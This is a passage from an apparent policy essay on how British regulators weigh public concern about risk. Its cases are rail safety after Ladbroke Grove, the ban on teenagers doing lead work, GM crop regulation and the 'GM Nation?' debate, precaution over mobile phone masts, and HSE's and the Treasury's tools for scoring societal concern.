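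Spackman asked whether the pressure for rail safety was mostly media noise or a considered ethical view. The jump in the value people placed on rail safety after Ladbroke Grove suggests that media coverage had some effect. But the citizens' study took place more than four years after the crash, and participants gave reasons for their choices. Their belief that it is worse to kill people who trusted someone else with their safety looks like an ethical view. The evidence that they wanted TPWS at £10.8 million per death prevented is much weaker.

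In a 2003 report for the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, Elliott and Taig suggested that train managers were wrong to assume that ever more safety equipment would satisfy the public. They said people doubted the industry's competence and wanted confidence in its managers. Elliott's later RAC Foundation report, *Transport safety*, found that passengers rarely think about safety on public transport because they take it for granted. People who rely on others in this way may be especially angry to learn that managers ignored warnings.

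This fits what happened at Ladbroke Grove. An automatic brake would have prevented the crash, but a competent response to a signal that eight drivers had already missed might have prevented it too. If distrust of managers was behind the public anger, TPWS could succeed technically without restoring trust. It did succeed technically, as Evans found no fatal accidents of the kind ATP prevents between the installation of TPWS and early 2012.

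### One value for road and rail

For a time, HSE put a higher value on preventing a rail death than a road death. It had used £2.65 million in its assessment of TPWS, and the industry was using £3.46 million for accidents with many deaths or risks close to intolerable (Hansard, 2002). In July 2002 the transport minister, David Jamieson, announced that HSE no longer encouraged a higher figure than the roads value of £1.14 million. He cited expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry and research on what individuals would pay for safety. The official values for rail and road have been the same since then.

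Later research for RSSB supported equal values for adults who act responsibly, but recommended a value 60% lower for those who do not, such as trespassers. Evans also notes that three major British studies found no case for valuing a death more highly because it happened in a large accident. This is some of the evidence that Hirst and Carter lacked when they gave large accidents extra weight, and it suggests that people do not want that extra weight, at least as users.

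Safety standards can differ even when the VPF is the same, because the law still requires rail companies to spend more than a measure's benefits are worth, up to the point of gross disproportion. Evans argues that this rule has become outdated. In the 1949 case that established it, the miner's widow had received £984 in compensation, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. The VPF in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. A court had good reason to require a large margin when it compared costs with such low compensation, but the modern VPF already reflects what people would pay for safety. Wolff said it was controversial whether the test still applied. The rail regulator, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), replied that Parliament would have chosen different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test.

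According to guidance from the International Railway Safety Council (2017), the British industry usually measures risk in "fatalities and weighted injuries" a year, which includes nothing for dread. Rail companies do not have to estimate public feeling, because the 2001 framework leaves that to whoever writes the regulations. Parliament made that judgement for TPWS, and Evans observes that the regulations bypassed the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable.

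As at major chemical sites, the number of people who could die in one accident can still affect a company's decision. It can change how far a safety measure's cost may exceed its benefit before the company treats the cost as grossly disproportionate. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for ORR and the current track operator, Network Rail, cites HSE's rules of thumb for this margin. The cost may be about twice the benefit where the risk to the public is low, and up to ten times where it is high.

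Arup looked at five areas of Network Rail's safety work and found that only the level crossings team was clear about which margin to use. Even that team calculated the ratio differently from the rest of the industry, adding any savings to the safety benefits rather than subtracting them from the cost, as RSSB's guidance does. If avoided damage and disruption are counted as savings, the ratio for TPWS is 5.6 under the team's method and 8.6 under RSSB's. Network Rail planned to introduce a new tool, closer to RSSB's method, in March 2025, and had commissioned work to make the margins consistent.

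The choice of margin would probably decide a case like TPWS. The Newcastle team told its participants that the average risk of death from train accidents was about 1 in 1.25 million a year, a level HSE would call broadly acceptable. A company that used a margin of two for such a low risk would reject TPWS by either method. If it raised the margin to ten because a single crash can kill 31 people, it would have to install TPWS.

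## Genetically modified organisms, lead work and ethical objections

Almost everyone who was angry about gas mains or missed rail signals wanted gas and trains made safer, not abandoned. Other people object to an activity itself because they think nobody should run the risk, and safety equipment will not satisfy them. HSE's 2001 framework allows for a ban on these grounds if society as a whole doubts that the risk should be run at all. HSE's only example concerns young people who work with lead. HSE also named genetic modification as a typical cause of societal concern, but relied on strict controls in that case.

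### Why under-18s may not smelt lead

The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 1998 barred employers from giving people under 18 certain jobs in lead smelting, lead refining and battery manufacture. *The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 2002* continue the ban. The forbidden jobs include smelting material that is at least 5% lead, cleaning the places where this happens, and mixing the paste for lead-acid batteries. Women who are able to conceive may not do these jobs either.

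HSE wrote in 2001 that the original reasons for such restrictions were mainly ethical. Seven sets of regulations made between 1907 and 1925 kept women, young people or both out of various kinds of lead work. The 1998 regulations replaced them with a far narrower ban, according to *The control of lead at work regulations 1998*, an HSE circular sent to inspectors in March 1999.

For women, the ban has a clear medical basis, because lead in a mother's blood can harm a developing foetus. There was hardly any medical basis for including young people at the time, and the circular told inspectors there was "no scientific evidence" that they were more susceptible to lead than adults. But there was "general concern" that young people needed more protection, because they might lack the awareness or maturity to judge the danger and employers might give them the dirtier jobs. Responses to HSE's consultation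 on the draft regulations confirmed that people still had this concern.

The objection is to exposing people who may be too young to judge whether the job is worth the danger, and who probably have little say over which tasks they get. Adults may still smelt lead. HSE's example therefore shows society refusing to expose one group to a hazard, which is a much narrower restriction than banning the hazard altogether.

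The ban did not follow the medical risk to young people closely either. For the ban, HSE chose the jobs most likely to raise a worker's blood lead to 30 micrograms per decilitre, even with every reasonably practicable precaution. Employers had to stop lead work for a woman who could conceive once her blood lead reached that level, but for a 17-year-old boy the level was 50. A boy at 35 micrograms could therefore go on cutting up scrap but could not mix battery paste, because that job might raise a worker's level to 30. He could also clean out tanks that had held leaded petrol, although the circular described the lead compounds in it as particularly hazardous.

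HSE now sees a medical reason to protect young people as well. In its consultation *The Control of Lead at Work Regulations (2002)* (2026), which closed in June, HSE said that excessive exposure can affect how their brains develop. It proposed much lower limits for everyone, because various health problems become observable at about 18 micrograms.

| Blood-lead level at which work with lead must stop (micrograms per decilitre) | Since 1998 | Proposed for October 2027 | Proposed for October 2029 |
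|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Women who can conceive | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Other workers aged 16 and 17 | 50 | 30 | 15 |

HSE would remove the separate limit for young people because it thinks the new adult limit would protect workers of any age, but it would keep the ban on young people doing work such as mixing battery paste. If the limit is safe for a 17-year-old, toxicology alone cannot explain the ban. One practical argument is that a blood test finds lead only after the worker has absorbed it, and about a fifth of monitored workers were above 15 micrograms between 2021 and 2024, but that concern applies to adults too. The rest of the case for the ban is still young people's inexperience and the feeling that this is not work for teenagers.

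Acting on that feeling does little harm. A boy who wants the job can have it at 18, and only 5,094 workers of all ages were under medical surveillance for lead in 2023/24. Protecting women disadvantages them more, because it can exclude them from the work for decades. The 1999 circular warned that employers might respond to the stricter limits by not employing women on lead work. In 2026 HSE dropped an even lower limit for women, partly because it might have looked like an attempt to keep them out.

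### Genetic modification in the laboratory

Genetic modification alters an organism's genes directly, often by adding genes from another species. HSE says it regulates only work "in containment", where physical, chemical or biological barriers limit contact between the organisms and people or the environment. This covers laboratories, animal houses, glasshouses and industrial fermenters. The environment department, Defra, oversees the sale of modified organisms and their release into the open.

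*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2000* applied at the time of the 2001 framework, and new regulations replaced them in 2014. According to HSE, the rules sort work into four classes by risk. Class 1 work poses little or no risk, and laboratories do not have to notify HSE of each project. They must notify HSE of each project in classes 2 to 4, and they also need consent for classes 3 and 4. HSE keeps a public register of notified work, and anyone may comment on a new class 3 or 4 project within 30 days, according to HSE's *The Public Register*.

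In 2001 HSE said that societal concern about genetically modified micro-organisms was reflected in "a high standard of control". It cited a legal duty to follow 14 principles of good practice in microbiology and workplace hygiene, and to keep up with developments in science and technology. Good practice usually comes from codes and guidance, but here the regulations made it compulsory.

The British public may have had little to do with this. The regulations put a European directive into British law, and HSE noted that the directive contained the same wording about good practice, so Britain would have had to adopt it even if nobody in the country had been worried. Some of the earliest concern also came from scientists, who were unsure whether they could predict the results of their own experiments.

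The scope of the British rules is better evidence of a national choice. *GM Legislation in UK and Europe*, a talk by Logan, an HSE official, describes the directive as limited to micro-organisms. Britain's regulations also covered larger organisms, including farm animals. But a laboratory had to notify HSE of work on these only if the modified organism was more dangerous to people than the unmodified one. HSE was therefore still regulating danger, and the rules contained no ethical ban on modifying an animal such as a sheep.

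Scientific uncertainty explains such rules at least as well as moral concern does. HSE follows the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. It applies the principle only when evidence or a plausible theory gives good reason to believe that serious harm could occur, and when the possible outcomes are also too uncertain to assess with enough confidence for a normal risk assessment.

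Once both conditions hold, HSE plans for credible ways in which the harm could happen. It might assume, for example, that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, but it accepts that a persistent lack may be some evidence of safety if people have searched thoroughly. A regulator that follows this policy can relax its controls as laboratories gain experience. That experience does not answer a moral objection, because someone who thinks that nobody should do the experiments will object however safe they prove to be.

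### The "GM Nation?" debate

HSE gave the release of modified organisms as an example of a hazard with possibly irreversible consequences, but it was not responsible for decisions about growing GM crops. Before deciding whether to allow commercial growing, the government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" in the summer of 2003. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that ministers pledged to take lay views into account alongside expert advice. One stated aim, quoted in *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004), was to inform the government about the "nature and spectrum of the public's views".

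The government also had three studies under way to inform the debate: an economic review, a review by a panel of scientists, and the farm-scale evaluations, field trials of how growing GM crops affected farmland wildlife. This division of work was sensible because the economists could estimate who would gain, the trials could reduce uncertainty about wildlife, and public meetings could deal with what people valued and whom they trusted.

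However, a House of Commons committee found in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) that the results of all three had come out too late. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting "an absurdly tight deadline". People therefore debated how GM crops might affect the countryside before they could see the results of trials designed to test this.

The debate involved more than 600 public meetings and produced over 36,000 questionnaires. It appeared to show that the public was overwhelmingly against commercial GM crops, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). But the respondents had volunteered. The Commons committee thought the debate had reached only a "self-selecting group" that already held views about GM, and had neither informed the wider public nor found out what it thought.

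A hypothetical example shows how far this can distort the result. In a country of 45 million adults, 9 million firmly oppose GM crops and 36 million do not. If one in 375 opponents fills in a questionnaire, but only one in 3,000 of the others does, the organisers receive 24,000 questionnaires from opponents and 12,000 from everyone else. Opponents are a fifth of the public but account for two-thirds of the responses. Collecting ten times as many questionnaires in the same way would not correct this imbalance.

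Researchers at Cardiff University, the University of East Anglia and the Institute of Food Research, who had behind-the-scenes access to the debate, tested for this bias. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the questionnaires with answers from a statistically representative sample. FoodNavigator reports the team's conclusion that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling in the UK, though this does not mean that most people welcomed GM crops.

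The organisers ran their own check, using smaller "narrow but deep" discussion groups. According to Open University teaching material, they used these groups in their report to argue that the general public was not "a completely different audience" from an activist minority. After two critics, Campbell and Townsend, questioned this, the organisers played down the claim and said the groups were valuable for following how participants' views changed.

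Governments across Europe had turned to events like this as new technologies became more controversial, and Levidow (2022) notes that critics often called the participants unrepresentative. But better sampling would not have answered every criticism. *Between policy and politics*, an article about "GM Nation?", distinguishes doubts about the accuracy of such exercises from doubts about their political aims and democratic basis. Even after a perfect survey of how many people object to GM crops, somebody must still decide whether their objection is a good enough reason to stop farmers from growing the crops or shoppers from buying them. The government had promised to consider the public's views, which left that decision with ministers.

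### Looser rules for gene-edited plants

Twenty years later, Parliament relaxed the law for some plants. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 covers "precision-bred" organisms. Morrison Foerster's *UK Finalizes Precision Breeding Rules for Plants* explains that a plant qualifies if its genetic changes could have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. The detailed rules are in *The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Regulations 2025*, which needed the approval of both Houses of Parliament, apply only in England and took effect on 13 November 2025.

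Until then the law had treated these plants like any other GM organism. Breeders faced extensive risk assessments, compulsory labelling and a long authorisation process (Whitmore, Barker and Randall, 2025, *Precision Breeding in England*). Breeders now ask Defra to confirm that a plant qualifies and to authorise its marketing. They need a second authorisation, from the Food Standards Agency, to sell it as food or animal feed (FSA, *Apply for a marketing authorisation*). Supporters expect benefits such as crops that resist disease and need less fungicide (Turchi and Cerfonteyn, *Precision Breeding Regulations Now Live*).

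The change in the law does not show whether people had stopped objecting or Parliament had overruled them. "GM Nation?" is a poor baseline for measuring any change in opinion, because a later survey with a representative sample would probably find less opposition even if nobody had changed their mind.

The Act may also avoid part of the objection. Someone who thinks it is wrong to put a bacterium's gene into maize may not mind a change that a breeder could have produced by crossing two potatoes. The older rules still cover plants with genes that conventional breeding could not have given them. A survey could test this by asking a new representative sample the 2003 questions about each kind of crop separately.

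The Act does much less for people who distrust the companies that sell the seed, since the same companies can sell gene-edited varieties. The end of compulsory GM labelling for these plants also makes them harder to avoid for people who still have a moral objection to them. Labels let those people avoid a product without preventing others from buying it.

England may have to change its rules again. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved the future sale of gene-edited crops (Clarke 2026, *EU lawmakers vote to commercialise gene-edited crops*). In November the UK and the EU announced an agreement on food trade, which they will implement in March 2028 (Harvey 2026, *UK-EU SPS agreement*). England keeps its own regime until 2028 (Morrison 2026, *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*), but what happens after that is uncertain because the EU's framework is more restrictive. If England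 does tighten its rules, the reason will probably be trade rather than renewed moral concern.

### Moral objection, uncertainty and distrust

People can oppose the same GM crop for different reasons, and asking only whether they are for or against it will not reveal those reasons. One person may believe that humans should not redesign living things. Another may fear that pollen will carry new genes to wild plants, with effects that nobody can predict. A third may expect the seed company to keep the profits and hide any problems.

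Thirty years of careful trials without any sign of harm ought to reassure the person worried about pollen. The complaint about profits would disappear if a public university developed the crop and gave the seed away. The person who thinks it wrong to redesign living things would still object in both cases.

| Reason for opposing an activity | What might answer it | What a safety regulator can do |
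|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how much harm it could do | Trials, monitoring and long experience | Require strict controls, then relax them if the evidence is reassuring |
| The company may break the rules | Openness and a good safety record | Inspect, publish information and prosecute |
| The wrong people will profit | Changes to competition, patent or trade law | Very little |
| The activity is wrong in itself | A moral argument, if anything | Report the objection to ministers and Parliament |

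Uncertainty is the easiest of these for HSE to act on, because reducing it is a large part of a safety regulator's job. But regulators listen to evidence of danger more readily than to moral arguments, so opponents have good reason to present a moral objection as uncertainty about safety. Officials may then commission more studies, which cannot settle a moral disagreement. Opponents feel ignored, and developers reasonably complain that no result would ever be good enough.

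Addressing distrust is partly HSE's job. Whether a laboratory follows its own procedures affects risk, and HSE accepted in 2001 that people might reasonably doubt that everyone would always observe the controls. Inspection and the public register are reasonable responses to that doubt. But making laboratories safer would not help people who think that a few seed companies have too much power over farmers. Their complaint is about economic policy, even if they also have fears about safety.

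Moral objections to young people doing lead work should be treated differently from moral objections to GM crops, because people agree far more about the first. In Michael Spackman's classification of societal concerns, protecting the young is a shared ethical preference, whereas GM crops are his example of a clash between ethical world views. The law had kept young people out of some lead work for most of a century when HSE reviewed the ban, so HSE was maintaining a judgement that society had already made. A safety regulator that banned GM crops on moral grounds would be imposing one side of an unresolved dispute on everyone else.

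HSE recognised that consultation cannot always produce agreement. It said that where people hold opposing views based on "deep-rooted beliefs", the Health and Safety Commission had to make the final decision or propose one to ministers. That may be reasonable when the dispute is about how strict a control should be. But HSE normally leaves the decision on whether to have the activity at all to Parliament, which can consider benefits outside a safety regulator's remit and whose elected members voters can remove.

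Parliament may still neglect a strongly held minority view, or approve a technology mainly because ministers want economic growth. But it has more choices than HSE does. For instance, it could permit gene-edited food but require a label for people who object to it on principle, even if the Food Standards Agency was satisfied that the food was safe.

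## Mobile phone masts and whether precautions calm or raise worry

When HSE claimed in 2001 that stricter measures can often allay societal concerns, Britain had just tried something similar with mobile phones. The government had adopted precautions against radio waves from phones and masts, partly to reassure people, although its experts had found no established harm at permitted levels. Psychologists later studied whether the precautions did reassure people. The health department, not HSE, led the policy, with advice from the National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB), the official adviser on radiation.

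### What the Stewart report found

The sociologist Adam Burgess (2005), in *Dial-a-scare*, traces the British scare to a 1996 Sunday Times headline that mobiles could "fry the brain". In April 1999 the public health minister, Tessa Jowell, told the NRPB to set up an independent inquiry. Her reason, quoted in *Managing the Possible Health Risks of Mobile Telecommunications* (Timotijevic and Barnett, 2006), was that although there was no consistent evidence of a health risk, it would be wrong to ignore continuing public concern.

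Sir William Stewart, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, led the inquiry by the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones. Its report, *Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), is usually called the Stewart report. Britain then had about 25 million mobile phones and 20,000 large base stations, the transmitters that most people call masts.

Strong radio waves heat body tissue, and NRPB had designed its exposure guidelines to prevent this. The Stewart group concluded that exposure below the guidelines did not appear to harm the general population. But some experiments suggested that weaker radio waves might have subtle biological effects, including on the brain, though these would not necessarily cause illness. There was little relevant research, phones had not been common for long, and some people might be unusually sensitive, so the group could not say that exposure below the guidelines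 was "totally without potential adverse health effects". It recommended precautions until better evidence was available. The clearest danger it found was using a phone while driving, even hands-free, which substantially increased the risk of an accident.

Masts typically exposed the public to radio waves hundreds or thousands of times weaker than the guidelines allowed. A phone held to the head could expose nearby tissue to levels more than a thousand times higher than people normally encountered from masts. Yet the people who gave evidence to the inquiry worried more about masts than phones, which the group called "paradoxical". It suggested that people choose to use a phone and benefit from it, whereas they have little control over a nearby mast, which may lower the value of their home.

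It was hard to tell how widespread the concern was. Ministers had received almost 600 letters in a year, and a parliamentary motion calling for precaution over masts had more support than any other of its kind. But when Stewart wrote to all 659 MPs, only six replied about their constituents' concerns. The Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones reviewed 641 press cuttings and 76 broadcasts, and found that 79% of media reports alleged harm to health. It accepted that most people could not be very worried, because they were buying phones so quickly. The evidence is consistent with strong concern among a minority, amplified by the press.

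### Anxiety as a harm to health

HSE's definition of societal concerns is about damage to institutions, but the Stewart group was more interested in the worried people themselves. In its view, a mast could harm its neighbours even if its radio waves were harmless, because people could suffer when a company put up an ugly mast near their home without consulting them. It also wrote that the anxieties some people feel when officials ignore scientific uncertainty "can in themselves affect their well-being".

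If anxiety is a harm, however, a precaution that makes people more anxious is harmful too. The group's argument therefore depends partly on how people react to its main recommendations:

- adopt international guidelines, which set limits for the public five times stricter than those for workers
- require full planning permission for all masts, including those under 15 metres, which had been exempt
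- publish a database of masts and check their emissions at random
- keep exposure from masts as low as the network allows
- keep a mast's strongest beam off school grounds unless the school and parents agree
- discourage children from making non-essential calls, and companies from promoting phones to them

NRPB saw no scientific justification for the stricter limits. The group preferred them because some members of the public might be ill and unusually susceptible to heating. It did not recommend even lower limits, because it had no satisfactory scientific basis for choosing a figure. It also decided against banning masts at schools, since a mast down the road could expose pupils to more radiation than one on the school roof.

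The advice about children rested on the possibility that phones had some unrecognised effect. If they did, children might be more vulnerable because their nervous systems are still developing and they will be exposed for more years. Children also absorb more energy for their weight. The group estimated that a five-year-old could absorb about 60% more than an adult from the same external field.

### What the government adopted

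The government accepted the stricter guidelines. According to Hansard (2001), it also published leaflets on phones and masts in December 2000, sent information to schools and began checking emissions from masts. The leaflet on phones advised people to keep calls short and to compare how much energy different handsets deposit in the body. It also advised under-16s to avoid non-essential calls. The government and the industry jointly funded the MTHR Programme, an independently managed research programme that began in 2001.

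These measures probably changed most people's exposure very little. Manufacturers told the inquiry that every phone on sale already met the international guidelines, and exposure from nearly all masts was far below the limits. The government also rejected the planning change that mattered most to people living near masts. In England, companies could still put up most masts under 15 metres without a full planning application, although they had to consult more.

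Reassuring the public was an explicit aim of the policy. Timotijevic and Barnett point out that the government, in its response, welcomed the report's recommendations on "measures to reduce public concern".

### Experiments with precautionary messages

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions reduce worry by increasing trust in the authorities, or raise worry because people take them as a sign that the danger is real.

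In the first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for radiation from phones and masts. Every version said that, according to an international commission, current limits protected the public adequately. One group read nothing about precautions. The other three groups each read one further sentence:

- the commission still recommended keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible
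- many local communities were demanding that companies keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals
- Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods

Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. All three groups that read about precautions felt more threatened on average than the group that did not. The difference was statistically significant for the messages about schools and Switzerland, and narrowly missed significance for the third (p = 0.074). The effect was small, as the published statistics imply that the messages explained about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

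In the second experiment, some of the 84 participants read that many local authorities wanted to involve residents in choosing mast sites, as a precaution. Those who read this had less trust in the protection of public health than those who did not, and the message explained about 6% of the variation in trust. They also felt slightly more threatened, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

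These results do not directly contradict HSE's claim, because none of the messages described Austria's own government tightening its controls. The message about Switzerland may have suggested that Austrians were less well protected than their neighbours, and the message about schools described a demand that may have gone unmet. A person could reasonably feel more worried after reading either message and still feel reassured if the Austrian authorities acted.

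A larger study, *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013), found weaker effects. It tested several kinds of precautionary message on 3,902 university students of social sciences or humanities in nine countries, including the UK. The results differed between countries and gave only partial support to the prediction that precautions increase perceived risk, but they gave no support to the idea that precautions reduce concern.

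Better wording may not help much. In an Australian study of 1,717 people, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) made precautionary messages more consistent and explained how the precautions worked, but neither change made people see less risk. People may worry because any mention of electromagnetic fields makes them think about danger, rather than because of the precautions themselves. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* reports that participants tended to see more risk after reading any brochure about the fields, even one that covered only technical matters.

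*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* tested whether precautionary messages could cause nocebo responses, which are symptoms brought on by expecting harm. Participants reported their symptoms before and after a sham exposure to a wireless network. Those who had read precautionary information did not develop more symptoms than the others. People who already thought the radiation was dangerous were more likely to report symptoms, whatever they had read. Precautionary advice may therefore raise worry slightly without causing the physical complaints that some people blame on masts.

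### How the British public responded

Most people in Britain never saw the official leaflets on mobile phones and masts. *Public responses to precautionary information from the department of health (UK)* reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,742 people. In *Precautionary Advice about Mobile Phones*, Barnett, Timotijevic and colleagues report that only 10% had come across the leaflet on masts and 15% the one on phones. People who knew of the leaflets were generally more concerned, but those who were already worried may have been more likely to pick one up.

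For their own study in late 2005, Barnett and colleagues recruited 173 people through advertisements and sent them a questionnaire. For each of the three pieces of official advice on phones, between 50% and 60% said it increased their concern. Yet participants tended to think precaution was worthwhile in principle. They were less sure that it showed good government, and those who trusted the government less on phone risks were much less likely to think it did.

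The study had no comparison group that read nothing about precaution, so it measured how people thought the advice affected them, not whether it made them more worried. The more worried people were, the more likely they were to say they would change how they used their phones (a correlation of 0.72). The two purposes of the advice therefore conflict, because a leaflet that calmed everyone might persuade few people to shorten their calls.

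Timotijevic and Barnett held eight focus groups, some of them with people who had protested against masts. Almost nobody knew that the government had adopted a precautionary approach, and many did not believe it when the researchers told them. Participants pointed out that companies were still putting up masts and that the government had made billions from selling mobile licences. A protester said the policy "makes me think that we're right, then, with our concerns". Some people who had not been worried found the policy reassuring, mainly because it showed that the government could respond to uncertainty. The researchers saw no sign that the advice had created new worries.

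The focus groups and the experiments produced different results partly because they gave people different ways to respond. Participants in the experiments could only rate the danger higher or lower, whereas people in the focus groups could say that the government was not being cautious at all. But focus groups cannot show how common that view is.

HSE's claim depends on people believing that someone is controlling the risk. Parents can ask to see an activity centre's licence, and someone has inspected the centre for them. Parents who followed the phone leaflet had to control the risk themselves by limiting their children's calls. Requiring full planning permission for every mast would have been a better test of the claim, because residents would have seen the council decide on each one.

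### Did official caution make the fear respectable?

Burgess argues that the government gave official standing to a fear that the press and a few campaigners had promoted. He calls the Stewart report "two reports in one", a sound review that found no significant evidence of harm and a political response to anxiety. The Stewart group's public meetings, he says, attracted only a handful of activists. In his view, ministers and scientists wanted to show they had learned from BSE, and phones were a convenient issue because everyone knew the network would stay.

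Burgess also thinks that gaps in knowledge, though they may justify more research, do not by themselves justify advising people to change their behaviour. His best example comes from January 2005, when NRPB published another report. Pinsent Masons' *Children face mobile phone risks, says study* reports that NRPB still found no hard evidence that phones were harming the public's health. But Stewart said at the launch that children under eight should not have a mobile phone, an age limit that Burgess thought seemed "picked out of a hat". The Sun's front page called mobiles "a danger to children".

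The public's behaviour supports part of this argument. Burgess, in *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution*, notes that about 42 million of Britain's 58 million people had a mobile phone by late 2001, despite years of alarming stories. That is good evidence that most people accepted the risk from phones, but much weaker evidence about masts, because someone can use a phone and still object to a mast outside their bedroom window.

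He also compares Italy, which passed the strictest limits in the world and had a great deal of public alarm, with Finland, which had the highest phone use and very little alarm. But Italy may have passed strict limits because people were already alarmed, so the comparison cannot show that the limits caused the alarm.

The main reply is that the government would have lost more trust by saying nothing. Before the inquiry, NRPB answered questions about health by saying that phones and masts complied with its guidelines. Drawing on 31 interviews, mostly with scientists, Stilgoe (2007) describes in *The (co-)production of public uncertainty* how this approach lost credibility. People had learned from BSE that official assurances could be wrong. The Stewart group also noted that BSE had seemed unlikely to pose a significant risk to people until the human form of the disease appeared. If phones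 had later turned out to be harmful, a government that had called them safe would have been in serious trouble.

Stilgoe also doubts that anyone can separate the science from public concern as neatly as Burgess does. Scientists had known for years about possible effects of weak radio waves, but treated them as interesting rather than worrying. Public concern gave scientists a reason to investigate them.

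Burgess and his critics could both be right, because a warning might raise worry now but preserve trust for later. The experiments cannot settle this because they recorded how people felt minutes after reading a few sentences, whereas trust in a regulator may depend on what it said over many years and whether it turned out to be right. Interviews with scientists cannot show what the public would have thought if the government had kept quiet.

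The government could also have taken a middle course by admitting gaps in the evidence and paying for research, without telling children to make fewer calls. Wiedemann and Schütz give some support for this. In both experiments, half the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient. That sentence had no significant effect on worry or trust, although the researchers thought it might have been too weak. On this evidence, people may react less to an admission of uncertainty than to the precautions that follow from it.

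### The 5G mast fires of 2020

The evidence on health has become more reassuring since 2000. Link, Abacioglu and Boehmert (2025) state that no evidence suggests harm from radio waves within the exposure limits. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Yet authorities still advise people on how to reduce exposure. In Britain, a later Department of Health leaflet repeated the advice that under-16s should use phones only for essential purposes and keep calls short. The Stewart group had recommended precaution until the science was more robust, but did not say how much evidence would be enough to end it.

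In spring 2020, a false rumour circulated that 5G mobile networks caused Covid-19 or helped it to spread. People set fire to dozens of masts in Britain and abused engineers in the street. Twenty years of precautions had not ended the controversy over masts.

The fires are weak evidence for Burgess's view, though. The rumour was about a new virus and a new network, and it spread in several countries during a frightening lockdown. Few people had seen the leaflets even when they were new, so they can hardly have calmed or alarmed many of those who heard the rumour in 2020. The arsonists were also a tiny minority, and we can infer little from their actions about what most people living near a mast thought. A survey that had followed such people since 2000, in places with and without strict planning rules, would test HSE's claim far better.

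## The dispute over giving public perception weight

The Stewart group judged how worried people were about phone masts largely from letters, press cuttings and public meetings. HSE had no better method, because its 2001 framework gave a figure only for accidents that kill many people at once. Over the next four years, HSE and the Treasury each produced a way of scoring public concern. Meanwhile, scholars in Britain and the United States were arguing about whether regulators should give public fear any weight in its own right.

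### HSE's gauging tool

HSE commissioned the consultancy AEA Technology and its subsidiary, Risk Solutions, to build a model that would estimate how much concern a hazard could cause. In the model, described in *Gauging Societal Concerns* (Mansfield, 2003), a group discusses a hazard and scores it from 1 to 7 on 26 items. These include whether the people at risk also get the benefits, whether the harm takes years to appear, whether experts disagree, and whether the organisation in charge has managed such risks badly before.

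A spreadsheet then combines the scores through a tree of "gates", much as engineers trace how small faults combine to cause an accident. A hazard gets a high overall score only if it meets three conditions. People must feel unable to make an informed choice to avoid or control it. Enough people must feel that it threatens them, others like them or things they value. It must also have some worrying quality, such as dread, unfairness or distrust. A frightening hobby that people take up freely should therefore score low.

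The spreadsheet also gives separate scores for six factors. In 2003 Bandle, Golob and Bristow presented these results for nuclear power and bicycles:

| Factor | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of informed choice | 6 | 2 |
| Size of the perceived risk | 6 | 3 |
| Outrage | 6 | 4 |
| Dread | 6 | 2.75 |
| Distrust of the scientific knowledge | 5.5 | 2 |
| Distrust of the managers | 5 | 1 |

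Mansfield thought the separate factors were more useful than the total. Two issues in his paper had almost the same total, 5.22 and 5.20, but dread was more important in the first and distrust of the science in the second. A regulator might respond to the first by looking for a safer design and to the second by asking independent scientists to check the evidence.

The developers had no hard data for calibrating the model. They compared its results with earlier psychological research and with people's own rankings of hazards. At the main workshop, three groups of HSE staff scored hazards that included gas pipelines, railway collisions, adventure activities and laboratory work with modified organisms. HSE then compared the scores with an initial ranking based on intuition. Agreement between the two would show that the model reproduces what HSE's staff expect people to fear, which may differ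 from what people actually fear. Mansfield did suggest using groups from the wider public.

Michael Spackman, in his review for Chilton and colleagues, thought the tool had some value but did little more than warn officials of trouble ahead. They could already get such warnings from the Department of Health's *Communicating about risks to public health*, a guide from the late 1990s that describes "fright factors". Spackman also thought HSE had confused two aims, understanding why people sometimes objected to its decisions and regulating in the public interest. A score of 6 for dread may help with the first aim, because it suggests there would be an outcry if a reactor had an accident, but it doesn't show whether HSE should make the operator spend another £10 million on safety.

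Mansfield also left open how much weight societal concerns should get, and listed it as a subject for further research. He asked whether it was better to reduce a large risk that worries nobody or a tiny one that worries many people. He suggested that where experts understand a risk well, it may be better to act on the technical evidence and explain why. He advised more caution where people distrust that evidence or think the risk is unfair.

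### When the Treasury would pay for reassurance

HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) gave other departments a similar tool. Officials score a risk from 1 to 5 on six indicators: how familiar it is, how well people understand it, how fairly its effects are distributed, how much people fear the harm, how much control they have over it, and how far they trust whoever manages it. The Treasury intended the scores to inform decisions rather than dictate them.

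It also partly answered Spackman's question by setting out when public concern might justify spending more than a cost-benefit analysis supports. To illustrate the normal limit, it gives £25 million to £38 million as an acceptable cost for a road safety measure that prevents 25 deaths.

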